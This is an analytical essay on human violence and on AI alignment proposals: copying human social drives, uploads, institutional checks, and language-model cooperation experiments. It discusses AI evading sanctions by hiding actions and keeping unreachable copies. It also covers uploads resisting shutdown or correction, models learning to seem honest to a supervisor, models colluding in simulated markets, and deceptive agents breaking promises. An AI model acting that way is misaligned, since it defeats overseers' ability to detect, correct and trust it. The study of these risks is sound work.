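Police strikes and national trends show how the amount of violence changes with the setting, but not who commits it. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 %* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) linked Swedish national registers to follow nearly 2.4 million people born between 1958 and 1980. It counted their convictions for violent crimes, excluding sexual offences, from 1973 to 2004.

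| Violent convictions per person | Share of population | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 0.1% | 19.8% |

Chance alone would have produced far fewer repeat offenders. If the 234,383 convictions had been distributed among people at random, about 350 people would have had three or more, but 24,342 did.

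Convictions probably exaggerate how concentrated violence is, because police watch known offenders more closely and a criminal record makes it harder to find lawful work. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain unless some people are much more prone to violence than others. Of those with 11 or more convictions, 98 per cent were men and 60 per cent had their first violent conviction before age 19. Hospitals had diagnosed 22 per cent of them with a personality disorder, compared with 0.4 per cent of matched people with no violent convictions.

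None of this shows that the differences are innate. A quarter of the most persistent offenders had a parent with a violent conviction, compared with 3.4 per cent of the non-offenders, but a parent can pass on violence through genes, by teaching a child to hit people, or both.

### How both findings can be true

Lewontin's distinction between differences among people and causes of change explains why a small violent minority is compatible with a large fall in violence. Imagine a town of 10,000 in which 100 people are violent by temperament, before and after the arrival of good courts and police:

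| Assaults in a year | By the 100 violent people | By the other 9,900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The institutions cut assaults by 90 per cent, but in both periods the violent 1 per cent commit 60 per cent of the assaults, about 150 times as many per person as the rest of the town. People's records therefore help predict who will offend next year, but it is more useful to know about the courts and police when predicting how many assaults there will be.

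Young men committed most of the violence whether the rate was high or low. Women made up roughly 5 to 12 per cent of homicide offenders in most of Eisner's records across 800 years, and 11 per cent of violent offenders in the Swedish study. Violent offenders in Douai, France, averaged 27 years old in the early sixteenth century, and American homicide offenders averaged 29 in 1999.

But institutions do not always reduce everyone's violence by the same proportion. Noblemen were once no less likely to kill than labourers, but they largely stopped killing, while killing by labourers declined less. In Fortaleza, the police strike mainly increased killing between gangs, whose members had rivals to attack and weapons to use. Most other residents were apparently no more inclined to kill when the patrols stopped.

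## Proposals to build AI on human social instincts or human minds

Where courts and police have reduced violence, they have done so among people who already feared pain and prison and cared what others thought of them. A machine may have none of these feelings. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to build AI by copying the instincts behind human decency, or even a whole human mind.

### Humans as working examples

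In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers who want an AI to care about something should study how people come to care about things. Many researchers started instead from a mathematical model of an ideal agent. In one well-known puzzle, the task is to design a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and would keep that goal after learning new physics. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already value diamonds. Something must cause this, so researchers can look for it, whereas nobody knows whether the puzzle has a neat solution.

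Turner and Pope wanted to understand what produces human values, not to reproduce a typical person. Supporters of this approach compare it to flight, since aeroplanes use the same aerodynamics as birds but can lift a ton, which no bird can. They are also encouraged by how much people differ. Picking the kindest person in a thousand means halving the field about ten times (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If so little selection can find someone much kinder than average, deliberate engineering might go much further.

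That hope assumes we can tell who is kindest. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston when they couldn't punish each other and far less when they could, so a ranking of kindness from one setting may not hold in another. The setting that matters most here is one where a person has far more power than anyone else, and hardly anyone has been in it.

In the same year, Cameron Berg asked why so many safety proposals rely on a human judge. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Few people would want a psychopath as the judge, so Berg inferred that these proposals depend on prosocial algorithms in an ordinary person's brain. He proposed that neuroscientists work out these algorithms mathematically and that engineers then build refined versions into an AI. If this worked, the human judge might become unnecessary.

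Critics replied that people also trust a judge for other reasons, such as decades of dealing with others and the ability to handle unfamiliar situations. A toddler who picks up a dropped object for a stranger has the social instincts but would make a poor judge. Berg answered that experience fine-tunes innate algorithms. This fits the evidence on toddlers and chimpanzees, but leaves open how much fine-tuning a machine would need.

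Berg also argued that greater intelligence need not spoil good motives, because intelligence and kindness are hardly related among people. But people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap he extrapolated across, and the most intelligent people live under the same laws as everyone else.

### How Byrnes thinks social instincts work

Byrnes describes what to copy in far more detail. He assumes that a brain-like AI would use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system receives a numerical reward and comes to favour whatever thoughts and actions led to it. The programmers choose what to reward. In humans, innate drives determine what is rewarding, for example by making it pleasant to eat when hungry and unpleasant to be hurt.

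It is hard to see how an innate drive could respond to something like a friend's disappointment. The brain learns that concept during life, and genes cannot specify in advance which brain cells will represent it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes published in 2024, suggests a solution in four steps:

1. Simple innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal that amounts to "I am thinking of someone".
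2. The brain learns to predict this signal, so the signal also comes on when the other person is elsewhere. Someone who fears spiders gets nervous in much the same way on hearing that there is one behind him.
3. The signal makes the brain ignore the state of its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the brain represents at that moment is its guess about the other person's feeling.
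4. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which already respond to the brain's own pleasure and displeasure, turn this guess into a reward or a penalty.

Two other things affect the result. One is whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and the other is how important the encounter feels. Byrnes draws diagrams instead of writing an equation, but the idea is roughly

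*reward* = *friend or enemy* × *importance* × *the other person's apparent feeling*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's disappointment counts as −2. If that person is a friend (+1) and the encounter matters a lot (3), the observer's reward is the product, −6, which feels bad. If the person is an enemy (−1), the reward is +6, which feels good. If the encounter hardly matters (0.1), the reward is only −0.2, even for a friend.

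*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: I want them to be happy | *Approval Reward*: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: I want them to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: I want to pick a fight |

The same circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because eye contact triggers it strongly, and a person who makes eye contact with me is usually thinking about me. I therefore learn to want that person to feel good about me in particular.

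Byrnes is confident about steps 1 and 2 and fairly confident about step 3, but he calls step 4 much more speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has found the groups of brain cells that would represent friend and enemy. Much of his evidence is that the theory fits everyday experience, which other theories could also fit.

### What each reward would do

Sympathy Reward has two serious flaws as a way to make an AI kind. It responds to how other people *seem* to be doing, so people can avoid the unpleasantness of someone's suffering by not looking at it. Byrnes writes that they can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or secretly fine. This would help explain dehumanisation.

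The other flaw is that Sympathy Reward favors making people feel good, even if they say they want something else, so a powerful AI with only that reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

Approval Reward works against both. Looking after a suffering friend is pleasant partly because others would admire it, and most people would condemn drugging others against their will. *Social drives 2* adds that people can get a little of this reward just by imagining approval. Byrnes guesses that they do so perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. They feel pride when they picture how good they would look to people they admire.

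He thinks this is also why people follow norms when they are sure nobody will find out. Past experience of disapproval still makes the act feel wrong, much as someone may stay nervous about a spider sealed in the box they are sitting on. He claims this only for the short term. Parking violations among diplomats in New York rose gradually, which is consistent with such a feeling fading, though the evidence is weak.

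Approval Reward also makes people flatter, hide mistakes and claim credit they don't deserve. It may be especially risky when combined with power. Byrnes observes that powerful people can choose their company and tend to choose admirers, and that those around them badly want to please someone important. A powerful person could therefore behave worse and worse and still feel approved of.

### What Byrnes would leave out

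The simplest change would be to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The AI would then never get either reward in the bottom row of the table, and it would feel no spite. Byrnes thinks it could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But anger seems to be one reason people in public goods experiments pay to punish free riders, so an AI without spite might need another motive for enforcing norms.

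In Byrnes's theory, the brain uses its own feelings to recognise other people's, so an AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others. He suggests keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or finding another way to label emotions.

He sees no use for loneliness, play, lust or the desire to be feared, and would not want an AI to have bloodlust or to seek status. But status-seeking is harder to remove than spite because, by his account, it has no instinct of its own and comes from the same Approval Reward that produces pride. Designers cannot delete status-seeking and keep pride, so they would have to influence which of the two develops.

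They would also have to decide who counts as a person. Human detectors for faces and voices respond reliably to family members and never to bacteria, but people disagree about many cases in between. An AI whose detectors missed some people might be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. If the detectors were too sensitive, the AI might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people, and animals would benefit indirectly through people's concern for them.

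### Whether empathy comes free

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that empathy needs no special mechanism. He thought that a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will generalise those predictions to other creatures, so that their pain feels bad because it resembles the brain's own. If he is right, a brain-like AI might develop empathy without being designed to.

*Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that look alike. Tofu resembles feta, but many people like only one of them. If watching someone else's injury never hurts, a learner will soon stop treating that injury as its own.

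Simulations support this reply. In 2025 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man reported experiments with simple artificial agents that had to keep an internal state, such as energy, at a healthy level. Some agents could observe a partner's state, while for others the partner's distress also worsened their own. Agents learned to help only in the second case. The simulated worlds were tiny, and an agent rewarded only for its own condition has no reason to help a partner that cannot affect it. Still, the experiments illustrate that an AI could know someone is in need and have no inclination to help.

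### Decency among equals

The most common objection to all these proposals is that human decency depends on a balance of power, which a very capable AI would upset. Fear of being caught is only one way decency might depend on that balance.

People also have to bargain with each other. Someone who cannot force his neighbours to do what he wants has to offer them something, and over time may learn to take their wishes seriously. A person who had held total power since childhood would instead have learned that he could end any conflict by destroying the other side.

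People may also support rules that protect the weak because they might one day be weak themselves. Suppose a healthy woman has a 5 per cent chance of falling seriously ill in any year, and a system of mutual help costs her 2 coins a year but would be worth 100 coins to her if she fell ill. Its average benefit to her is 0.05 × 100 = 5 coins a year, which is more than it costs, so she has a selfish reason to support it. If she could never fall ill, she would pay 2 coins a year and get nothing back.

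The way an agent wins approval might change with its power. Ordinary people who want admiration usually have to do something admirable, or at least seem to. Byrnes, voicing his inner pessimist, warns that a superintelligent AI could instead brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected more broadly that human niceness arose from very particular circumstances. Our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and allies, and the easiest way for their brains to understand others may have been to use themselves as a model. A mind that developed differently, he argued, could learn to cooperate in some other way, for instance by calculating when cooperation would benefit it, and would have no reason to be kind when it wouldn't. This is a strong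 reason not to expect kindness to appear by accident. It is a weaker objection to Byrnes's proposal, because he wants to build kindness in deliberately, but if Soares is right, Byrnes would probably have to get many details right.

### People who care about the weak

Some human behavior does not fit the objection. Parents love infants who have no power over them, and some people refuse to eat meat because they care about animals that could never retaliate. Supporters of copying human instincts argue that designers need only learn how such people come to care, since they would be building one mind rather than governing a population. They add that we learn little about the mechanism behind this care by observing how most people treat animals, and that an engineer who understood the mechanism might be able to strengthen it.

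These examples show that a mind can care about the weak. They are weaker evidence that it would still do so with unlimited power, because parents and vegetarians live under laws and among neighbours. Parents also have an instinct to care for children in particular.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's inner optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about three decades, as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is an imperfect example because his government detained political opponents without trial, and he still needed ministers, voters and foreign investors.

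### Pride without an audience

The optimist's better argument is that people can care how they would look to someone who will never see them. Some people, for example, try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can manipulate a cartoon character into approving of them, so an AI with this kind of motive has no reason to manipulate anyone.

The pessimist replies that pride may need occasional contact with real people to keep working properly, since people who are isolated or have unchecked power can start to behave in strange or harmful ways. The optimist wonders whether engineers could find the mechanism behind this need and adjust it so that an AI would need less contact than a person does.

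Byrnes thinks any adjustment would face a dilemma. Suppose programmers train an AI to feel good about acts that people label honest. If they keep adding labels, the AI will eventually face situations where the labels no longer match what they meant by honesty, perhaps because of technology that the labellers don't understand. If they stop, the AI's feelings will stay tied to an outdated picture of the world. He leans towards continuing to add labels, partly because people are in the same position.

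The pessimist also worries that an AI that wanted everyone to feel pleasure and to respect social norms itself might gradually shift those norms until they allowed the heroin drips. The optimist answers that an AI proud of its influence on the world would notice what it was doing and object, and that most people feel some sympathy and do not drug their friends. Byrnes concludes that the drift is avoidable in principle, but nobody knows what balance of sympathy and pride would prevent it.

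In response to the equal-power objection, he tentatively argues that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power if they formed in the right way. He illustrates two ways they can form with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may take up wine because people he admires think it is impressive (*person-first*), or he may love the taste, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then be proud of being like them (*desire-first*).

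Programmers could use the person-first route by choosing whose approval an AI seeks. They would have more control over this than parents have over whom their teenagers admire, but they could not easily control what the AI did to win approval. Suppose a supervisor, Hugh, praises 100 answers, of which 90 are honest and 10 are flattering falsehoods he misses. The rule "be honest" accounts for 90 of the rewards, while "seem honest to Hugh" accounts for all 100. Byrnes also expects the second rule to be easier to learn, because it predicts Hugh's reaction directly.

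He therefore prefers the desire-first route. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain them clearly, and then take pride in its own honesty. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found, even if they did not want to hear it.

Byrnes admits that this describes his own temperament, and he is unsure how a love of understanding turns into pride in honesty. Inferring good conduct from a proud self-image also seems risky, since the people with the strictest standards in the study by Aycinena and colleagues tended to be less honest. Byrnes writes of his own plan that "I hate it and expect it to fail", but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

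### Drives, minds and records

An *upload* would avoid the need to grow good motives from scratch, because it would start as an adult with a character that others already knew. Companies already use a different kind of copying when they train language models on human writing. In that case the thing copied is a record of behaviour. These methods preserve different parts of what makes people cooperate:

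| | Brain-like AI with human-like drives | Upload of an adult | AI trained on records of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | Those that designers choose and manage to reproduce | Kept, if the copy is accurate | Not copied directly, though their effects appear in the records |
| Upbringing | Replaced by training | Kept as memories and habits | None of its own, but it learns from many people's accounts |
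| Learned norms | Has to learn them | Kept at first | Can imitate them, and also people who break them |
| Peers of similar power | Only if comparable systems exist | Only if comparable systems exist | Only if comparable systems exist |
| Mortality | Lost | Lost, if it has backups | Lost |
| Inability to duplicate | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The last three rows are almost the same for all three methods because they concern a being's circumstances rather than its mind. Even a perfect copy of a person would lack those circumstances unless other people deliberately restored them.

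Copying only human drives leaves the most to chance. Human instincts have always developed in children who are small, weak and dependent on others for many years. Adults encourage them to share, and other children hit back. An AI that learned quickly and soon became stronger than its teachers might develop different habits from the same drives.

Records of behaviour include many learned norms, but they come mostly from people in ordinary circumstances. In the invented town, steady and wary people both give 16 coins when their neighbours are watching. If an AI were trained only on records from that setting, we could not tell from them whether it would give 12 coins or 4 when unwatched. Records of people with great power do exist, but many describe rulers who abused it, such as Leopold II.

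*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, counts as an upload any sufficiently accurate simulation of a particular person, even one based on statistics about that person's behaviour instead of a brain scan. A simulation based on such statistics could be very accurate in familiar situations but wrong in unfamiliar ones.

### Why a trustworthy person might make a dangerous upload

*3. Uploading* argues that uploads would be dangerous unless safe AI came first, whereas some people hope that uploading could itself make AI safe. Having human desires is different from wanting what is good for other humans. Most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, but they also have interests of their own, which is why societies have locks and police. The essay adds that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, though it concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample.

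An accurate upload of a kind and honest woman would presumably be kind and honest at first. But it could also run faster than a brain, copy itself and alter its own mind. At 100 times human speed, it would experience almost two years in a week, so its values could change a great deal before the woman's friends noticed.

Copying would also free an upload from needing other people's obedience, a need that has limited every human ruler. An upload with 1,000 copies of itself would have a staff who refused only what it would refuse. Backups could also help an upload keep power, because it need not die. Bueno de Mesquita argues that Mobutu lost control once his supporters learned that he was dying.

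Several uploads of different people might restrain one another, but only while they stayed roughly equal. *3. Uploading* predicts a race in which the upload that improves fastest ends up in charge of everyone, including the other uploads. It suggests giving all the copies of a person one shared vote, and either banning the riskiest abilities or attaching conditions to them. To enforce these rules, it proposes a legal system run by trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the most intelligent upload. This legal system would be an institution, and building it would require the safe AI that uploading was supposed to replace.

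The essay may underestimate what people could do with an upload before giving it any power. Researchers could run it slowly, test it repeatedly in simulated situations where it believed nobody could stop it, and study or edit its brain directly. No ruler has ever gone through such a test. But the upload might guess that it was being tested, and experimenting this way on what may be a conscious person would itself be a serious wrong.

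Byrnes has more practical doubts about emulating human brains. If brain-like AI arrived before anyone could scan a human brain in enough detail, researchers would need a way to record trillions of connections between brain cells within a year or two. Even with a complete scan, it would be hard to run the emulation without slowly changing its personality. He would be glad if scanning came first, but does not count on it.

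### Whether safe motives must be human-like

All these proposals assume that an AI is safer if its motives resemble a person's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes this in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. He accepts that strange motives would be disastrous in an AI that was trying to shape the long-term future on everyone's behalf, since even a small error could ruin the result. But he wants to build an AI that instead follows instructions and rejects any opportunity to escape control or seize power.

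Carlsmith thinks safety depends on how the AI weighs such an opportunity. It might be satisfied with what it can get by behaving well, unwilling to break the rules, afraid of failing, or uninterested in power. A strong enough unwillingness could keep it safe even if its reasons would make no sense to a human. He compares this to image-recognition software, which makes mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

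Carlsmith grants that the comparison has a weakness, because an AI that wanted something badly might search for loopholes in its own rules, whereas image software does not search for pictures that will fool it. He also thinks that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how it will behave in a new situation, and that relying on strange motives in an AI more intelligent than we are would be extremely dangerous. Human-like motives therefore have an advantage, because people have long experience of them.

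But designers would not want everything in that experience. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. A faithful upload would probably also resist if its makers decided to switch it off or correct its values.

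## Proposals to surround AI with institutions

Some researchers want to treat AI much as a bank treats its clerks. A bank can let clerks handle cash without knowing whether they are good people, because it counts the cash every evening and can dismiss or sue a thief. If rules, reputations and rivals of similar power do much to keep people decent, building equivalents around AI might be easier than copying human motives.

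### AI that can read a society's norms

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, thinks companies are wrong to train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers or on a written list of principles. Norms can change quickly, as expectations about masks did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A principle such as "due process" also means little without courts to decide what it requires in a particular case.

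She wants AI to have *normative competence*, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept and punish. Suppose a worker earns a dollar for each box he carries across a room, and one day finds a vase in his path. A robot that had learned only to move boxes would knock it over. The worker walks around it, though his contract doesn't mention vases, because he can imagine his employer docking his pay or his neighbours thinking him a fool.

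Hadfield's laboratory is testing whether an AI newcomer learns a group's rules better if it pays special attention to what the others punish. She also wants to build digital institutions, such as a service that AI systems could query during a task to check whether an action would be acceptable. Juries of ordinary citizens could judge AI behaviour as part of training. A register could link every AI agent to a responsible person or company. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as it treats corporations, so that people could sue an agent itself for breaking a contract and a court could seize its assets.

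A person or an AI can have normative competence without wanting to follow norms. People who score high on psychopathy usually know the norms they break, and an AI that could predict what people punish could use this knowledge to avoid getting caught. Hadfield's AI would therefore still need either a motive to follow norms or someone able to enforce them.

### Roles, auditors and internal markets

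Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect billions of AI agents to work with people and with each other. They compare the current practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment* instead. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, no matter who fills them, and AI agents could have similar roles with fixed duties and limits.

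They also propose that governments build AI systems to audit other AI systems. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the executive branch's risk assessments are constitutional. Companies' AI systems would also check the government's, and people would keep roles throughout.

The essay offers examples instead of a detailed design, and it understates how much depends on who fills a role. Holding the office of judge doesn't stop someone from taking bribes. Italy gave all its regional governments the same powers, but some worked far better than others.

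In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes building the institution inside a single AI. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for a limited budget of computing power, and those that contribute more would get more. Chai bases this on property rights, which make theft less worthwhile than trade without making people less greedy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exploration module finds a shortcut worth 10 units of budget, but the shortcut breaks a rule and the rules module can impose a penalty of 15. A plan that follows the rules and is worth 6 would then be the better choice. People would decide which modules exist, set the terms of competition and monitor the results. But something has to measure each module's contribution, and modules may learn to score well on a faulty measure. Chai accepts that no institution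 removes self-interest, and hopes only that bad behaviour can be detected, penalised and corrected.

All these proposals assume that the surrounding institutions are worth obeying. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI can do exactly what its company wants and still harm people if the company's goals are bad. For example, a user's wish for friendship becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then "quarterly revenue" in the market. They therefore want to reform institutions and AI together.

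### Putting language models into the same games

Researchers have begun to test whether institutions affect AI. They have language models play the games that economists use with people. Each player is a copy of a model that receives the rules and the history of play as text and replies with a move.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and two weaker models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told each model to maximise its own points. Without any institution, the newer models almost never cooperated.

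The researchers then added institutions one at a time. In some versions, players met the same partner repeatedly, or met new partners whose records they could see. In others, players voted on a mediator to make their moves for them, or on a contract that imposed payments for certain moves. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives the results for a simulated population in which users switch to whichever models earn the most.

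| Institution | Share of the possible gain | After users switch to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

A contract can make cooperation the better choice even for a completely selfish player. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

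The models responded to reputation less well than people seem to. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more when their reputation was at stake than when they dealt repeatedly with the same partner, whereas the models cooperated more with a repeated partner. Extra information about partners' past partners made the models cooperate less.

### Sanctions and written bans

In some settings, cooperation between AI systems can harm other people. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products. The firms could raise profits at customers' expense by taking one product each. In an earlier study with the same kind of market, models had learned to do this without exchanging messages.

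The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no rules, 50 per cent of the markets ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In the third condition, software monitored the market for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions, and firms could regain good standing. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of markets.

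The fines follow a simple rule. Collusion stops paying when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance of triggering a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the firm and *G* is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the chance of a sanction is 40 per cent, the sanction must cost at least 250. Like New York's diplomats, the models changed their behaviour when breaking the rules began to cost them something. But the experimenters' software could not take bribes, and the firms could not attack it.

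*Bias Cascade* (2026) offers weak evidence, from a single run of a public goods game, that sanctions between players can also work. Without punishment, contributions fell from 46 per cent of the endowment to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49 to 56 per cent and stayed there, although nobody punished anyone after the start.

### Models that choose their own rules

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people gradually moved to the group with sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute.

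| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93%* | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

*In the final periods.

Llama and GPT-4o chose the same institution as people but used it differently, giving many rewards and hardly any punishments. The o1-mini model, which works through problems step by step before answering, mostly avoided sanctions and contributed little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads models towards self-interest. But these models are now old, and newer models without such reasoning also defected in the *CoopEval* games.

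Models also seem unlikely to propose punishment by peers. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties for an overseer or the simulation to impose, but never that one agent should give up its own resources to punish another. This need not be a defect, since large human societies also leave most punishment to officials.

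In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five AI agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the laws that passed were binding. Eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each played five times in each condition.

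When fish were plentiful, 30 of the 40 communities with lawmaking finished the game without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 without it. This difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. When there were too few fish for five agents, lawmaking hardly helped. One of 40 communities with lawmaking avoided starvation, compared with none without it. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the number from one to 11. Sharing was easier for those who had something to spare, as it was among the Agta.

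Choosing a leader may help more than writing laws. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents in a similar commons elected a leader from several candidates, who ranged from altruistic to competitive. The leader set a policy, but each agent still decided privately how much to take. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent.

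### Talk helps honest agents and liars

Communication can also reduce over-use of a commons, according to a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026). But the effect depends on who is talking.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, assigned neutral, benevolent or deceptive characters to copies of Gemma 3, a small model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they randomly reversed one move in ten, so a player could not be sure whether a partner had meant to defect. Talking let neutral players explain themselves, and their chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9 to 22 per cent. Deceptive players broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, but their partners could respond by refusing to cooperate.

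The victims had no such remedy when the agents shared a resource. In a four-player game with one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, the deceptive agent earned 3.8 points a round when the players couldn't talk and 7.1 when they could. Each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.1 points a round to 1.4 when they could talk. The deceptive agent could promise to help maintain the resource and then leave the work to the others, much as a free rider does in a human group without punishment.

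### Whether institutions affect models as they affect people

Some models hardly respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put copies of a model in groups of six, gave each copy 40 units, and asked each group to contribute a total of 120 units over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members risked losing everything they had left, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100 per cent. A group does best by contributing nothing if the risk is below 50 per cent, and by contributing exactly 120 units if it is higher. Human groups mostly reach the target when the risk is high.

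Four of five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even at zero risk, when the money was wasted. Several correctly identified the strategy that would pay more but did not follow it. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced these wasted contributions in most of them, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Similarly, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by older Qwen models stayed level or rose over a public goods game, whereas human contributions decline.

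The fair shares in this study and the near-total defection in *CoopEval* may partly reflect the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, while Huynh and colleagues' basic version used the term "climate account" and said the group "must" reach its target. How cooperative a model is in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how cooperative it will be under other instructions.

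Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, directly compared older models with people, but only on their stated willingness to help. Regulations raised the models' willingness most consistently. Economic incentives worked well on people but had mixed effects on the models.

Institutions often change language models' behaviour in the same direction as people's, but the size of the effect varies widely and some models hardly respond. The evidence is strongest for sanctions and contracts. Even these results may not carry over to other kinds of AI, because language models learn from writing by people who grew up with laws and reputations. Their training data may also include descriptions of the experiments they are repeating.

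### Why human institutions hold together

The main objection to these proposals is that human institutions depend on human motives and on a rough balance of power. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) asks readers to imagine a society in which anyone might be a traitor. You couldn't be sure a burglar alarm would protect you, because the installer might be a thief and the people vouching for the company might be its accomplices. The same doubt would apply to whoever counts the votes, collects the taxes or guards the weapons.

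Byrnes argues that real societies avoid this because perhaps 99 per cent of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. He attributes this to Approval Reward. When nearly all police officers and judges are honest, they can find and remove the few who aren't. Checks and balances alone are not enough, he says, because a corrupt country doesn't become like Switzerland just by adopting a good constitution. He expects brain-like AI to lack pride in following norms by default, so a society of such systems would be like the one with the untrustworthy alarm installer.

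The 99 per cent figure is a guess, and it looks high if it means people who never bend the rules, because only about half of the students in the die-rolling experiment seemed completely honest. Institutions can also pay people to enforce rules, for instance with a share of each fine, but somebody still has to check that the fines are genuine. The rest of the argument fits the evidence from the 16 cities, where the option to punish did little good if people used it for revenge.

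A large imbalance of power makes it even harder for sanctions to deter an AI. The rule is that *p* × *S* must be at least *G*. A very capable AI could lower *p*, the chance of a sanction, by hiding what it did. It could lower *S*, the loss from the sanction, by keeping copies of itself and money where no court could reach them. *G*, its potential gain, might also be far larger if it could take control of the institution itself. The fines in the market experiment worked because the firms could do none of this.

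Byrnes takes no side on whether language models would keep their human-like behaviour as they became more powerful, partly because he doubts they can become that powerful. He also accepts that if engineers could make almost all AI systems care about norms, ordinary institutions might work for them too. His objection therefore counts against relying on institutions alone.

### Whether AI systems could check one another

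A single AI may be too powerful for people to restrain, but other AI systems might be powerful enough to restrain it. Evans and colleagues compare this to the American founders' idea that power must check power. Foragers do something similar when they unite against a bully who could beat any one of them.

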